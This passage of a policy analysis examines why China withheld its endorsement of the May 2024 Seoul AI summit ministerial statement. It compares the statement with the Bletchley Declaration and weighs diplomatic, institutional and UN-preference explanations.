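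China has since kept up its work on AI through other channels. In May 2026 its ambassador to the United Nations co-chaired a meeting there on helping countries build AI capacity (Fudan University, *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation*, 2026). By October the newsletter AI Safety in China was discussing what would come next in the China–US talks on AI, after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump.

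### Objections to the wording

China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration six months before the Seoul summit, so if it objected to the Seoul statement's wording, it most likely objected to something the ministers had added or strengthened.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Gravest risks | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, with particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation | Severe risks from models that help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight |
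| Risk thresholds | None | A plan to identify them, with the ambition of having proposals before the next summit |
| Testing | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations | Governments also have an "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations |
| Institutions | Support for an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety | A "unique role" for AI safety institutes "and other relevant institutions", which will share methods and data |
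| Human rights | Welcome for efforts to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms | The same concern, plus consistency with international human rights law "in accordance with each state's obligations" |
| National differences | Policies may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks | Governments have "different domestic capacities" and act in their "respective jurisdictions" |
| Leaders' session | No separate leaders' text | Priorities "discussed on day 1", with no mention of the Seoul Declaration by name |

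The thresholds are the most clearly new part of the statement, and a government wary of outside limits on its AI industry could have objected to them. But the commitment is mild, because the ministers leave each government to manage risk in its own jurisdiction.

The idea also had Chinese supporters in the room. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, who did not speak for Beijing, told the ministers' session that countries should agree on red lines, test for early signs that a model was approaching them, and prepare responses for when "certain risk thresholds are crossed". Zhipu AI had promised the day before to set its own thresholds, and it is hard to believe that a leading Chinese developer would have done so if its government found the concept unacceptable. Neither fact shows what the government thought of thresholds set jointly by governments.

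The passage on safety institutes could also have been awkward for China, which had no body of that name and was not part of the network of institutes that the leaders had agreed on the day before. But the ministers' phrase "other relevant institutions" would have covered the Chinese organisations that Tse described to them, a government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories that were already testing models. Countries also didn't need an institute to sign. CSIS counted only five countries that had set one up or announced one, so most of the 27 signatories had none.

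A country could endorse the ministers' statement without endorsing the leaders' Seoul Declaration, which the ministers never cite. They do take their three priorities from the first day's discussion, held without China. The leaders at Bletchley had also met without China, but that summit produced a single declaration for all participants. In Seoul a smaller group agreed its own text first, and Chinese officials may have resented being asked to build on it. But seventeen other countries outside that group signed the ministers' statement without apparent difficulty.

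Human rights language is a weaker explanation for why China stayed out, since China had already accepted the phrase "human rights and fundamental freedoms" in the opening paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government. The Seoul statement's reference to human rights *law* is firmer, though the ministers qualify it with each state's own obligations.

No published analysis ties China's absence to a particular clause. The best support for the view that China objected to the statement's substance comes from the military summits, where it also backed a general first text and declined a more practical second one. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that the 2023 meeting had been about "creating shared understanding" and that governments were now moving towards action, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. The Seoul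 ministers similarly wrote that they wanted to focus on "actionable items".

Even so, declining to endorse a text is poor evidence of disagreement with any one part of it. The 2024 blueprint included the principle that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, and Fortune ran AFP's story as *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control those decisions.

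### The United Nations and China's own initiative

In October 2023 Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of Chinese proposals for how countries should govern AI. Mao pointed to this initiative after the military summit. *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, argues that China prefers frameworks led by the United Nations to agreements it sees as dominated by the West. The argument was meant to explain China's refusal of the blueprint, but it easily applies to the ministers' session in May as well.

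There is good evidence that China did prefer to govern AI through the United Nations. On 1 July 2024 China introduced a resolution on AI capacity-building at the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. China Daily reported that the Shanghai Declaration, which China issued that month at its annual AI conference, supports the United Nations as the primary platform for AI governance.

However, this preference cannot by itself explain China's refusal at Seoul, because China held it throughout. Xi launched the initiative before Bletchley, where China signed anyway, and China later signed in Paris and New Delhi, though neither summit was a UN meeting. The preference may have made China more reluctant to sign, so that a text needed to be either very general or particularly welcome to China.

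Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gave Republic World a related explanation of the military case, saying that Beijing is reluctant to join agreements it did not help design. This would also fit the ministers' statement if the hosts drafted it without much Chinese input. The explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested for now because there is no public account of who drafted the statement or what China proposed.

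### Relations with the hosts and the United States

The summit fell in a bad week for China's relations with Britain. According to the foreign ministry's transcripts, Wang told Britain on 22 May to stop "political manipulation" over alleged Chinese spies. On 23 May, he accused it of "fanning the flames" in Ukraine, after the British defence secretary alleged that China was supplying, or would supply, lethal aid to Russia. On 24 May, he protested against the prosecution in London of a manager from Hong Kong's trade office.

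China also had friction with the United States. On 21 May it protested against American congratulations to Taiwan's new leader, and the next day it defended sanctions on a former US congressman. But the two governments were talking about AI. Their first dialogue, in Geneva on 14 May, produced very limited consensus and no agreement, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, though Wang spoke warmly of continuing the talks.

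China's relations with South Korea were improving, so it would have been a bad time to snub the Korean hosts. The two countries' foreign ministers had met in China on 13 May, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Korea-China Foreign Ministers' Meeting (May 13)* (2024). Days after the AI summit, Premier Li Qiang arrived in Seoul for the first three-way summit with South Korea and Japan in more than four years, as Mao noted in the Chinese foreign ministry's briefing of 27 May.

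The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada attributes China's caution more broadly to rivalry with the United States. Its analysts think that American export controls, which have limited China's access to advanced chips, make Beijing cautious about frameworks that could slow its progress further. This is a sensible account of Chinese caution in general, but American support evidently doesn't determine whether China endorses a particular text. Of the seven texts, both countries endorsed three, the United States alone endorsed two, China alone endorsed one, and neither endorsed the one in A Coruña.

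Britain and South Korea were among the co-hosts of both 2024 meetings where China withheld its endorsement, which gives some support to the idea that bad relations with the hosts were the reason. But China signed at Bletchley, where Britain was the sole host.

### Time and authority

Chinese officials may have lacked the time or the instructions to agree. No one is known to have argued this, but it is somewhat plausible, because governments were still consulting on the summit declaration the day before the summit opened, and a delegation that receives a text late often has to refer it to its capital.

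At most, this explains why China did not endorse the statement on the day. China could have joined late, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration, but it had not done so by the time it signed in Paris nine months later. China also endorsed the New Delhi declaration with hardly any representatives there, so that decision presumably came from Beijing. This makes a lack of authority among the delegates in Seoul seem less important.

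### A limit to the consensus, or one abstention

In its background section, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, briefly interprets China's absence as a limit to the Bletchley consensus. The paper's own analysis covers 44 Chinese and American documents, mostly domestic policies and company papers, and deliberately excludes international declarations. It found at least moderate overlap between the two countries on every major category of AI risk it tracked except privacy, so a general disagreement about the dangers of AI is unlikely to have kept China off the Seoul list.

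The British hosts' note on China in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* implies the second reading, that Seoul was a single abstention by a government that remained engaged. Later events support this reading. China signed at the next two summits in the series, and Chinese institutions later set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, their counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the association partly to Chinese experts' invitations to forums such as Bletchley, which helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China.

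The second reading describes China's conduct better, but it is less convincing about the substance of what the ministers agreed. In New Delhi, China endorsed the same text as 25 of the 27 countries that had signed in Seoul, but that text contains no thresholds and does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The participants instead refer to voluntary measures and "respecting national sovereignty". China's signature shows that it was willing to stay in the summit series, but not whether it would accept the plan it did not endorse in May 2024.
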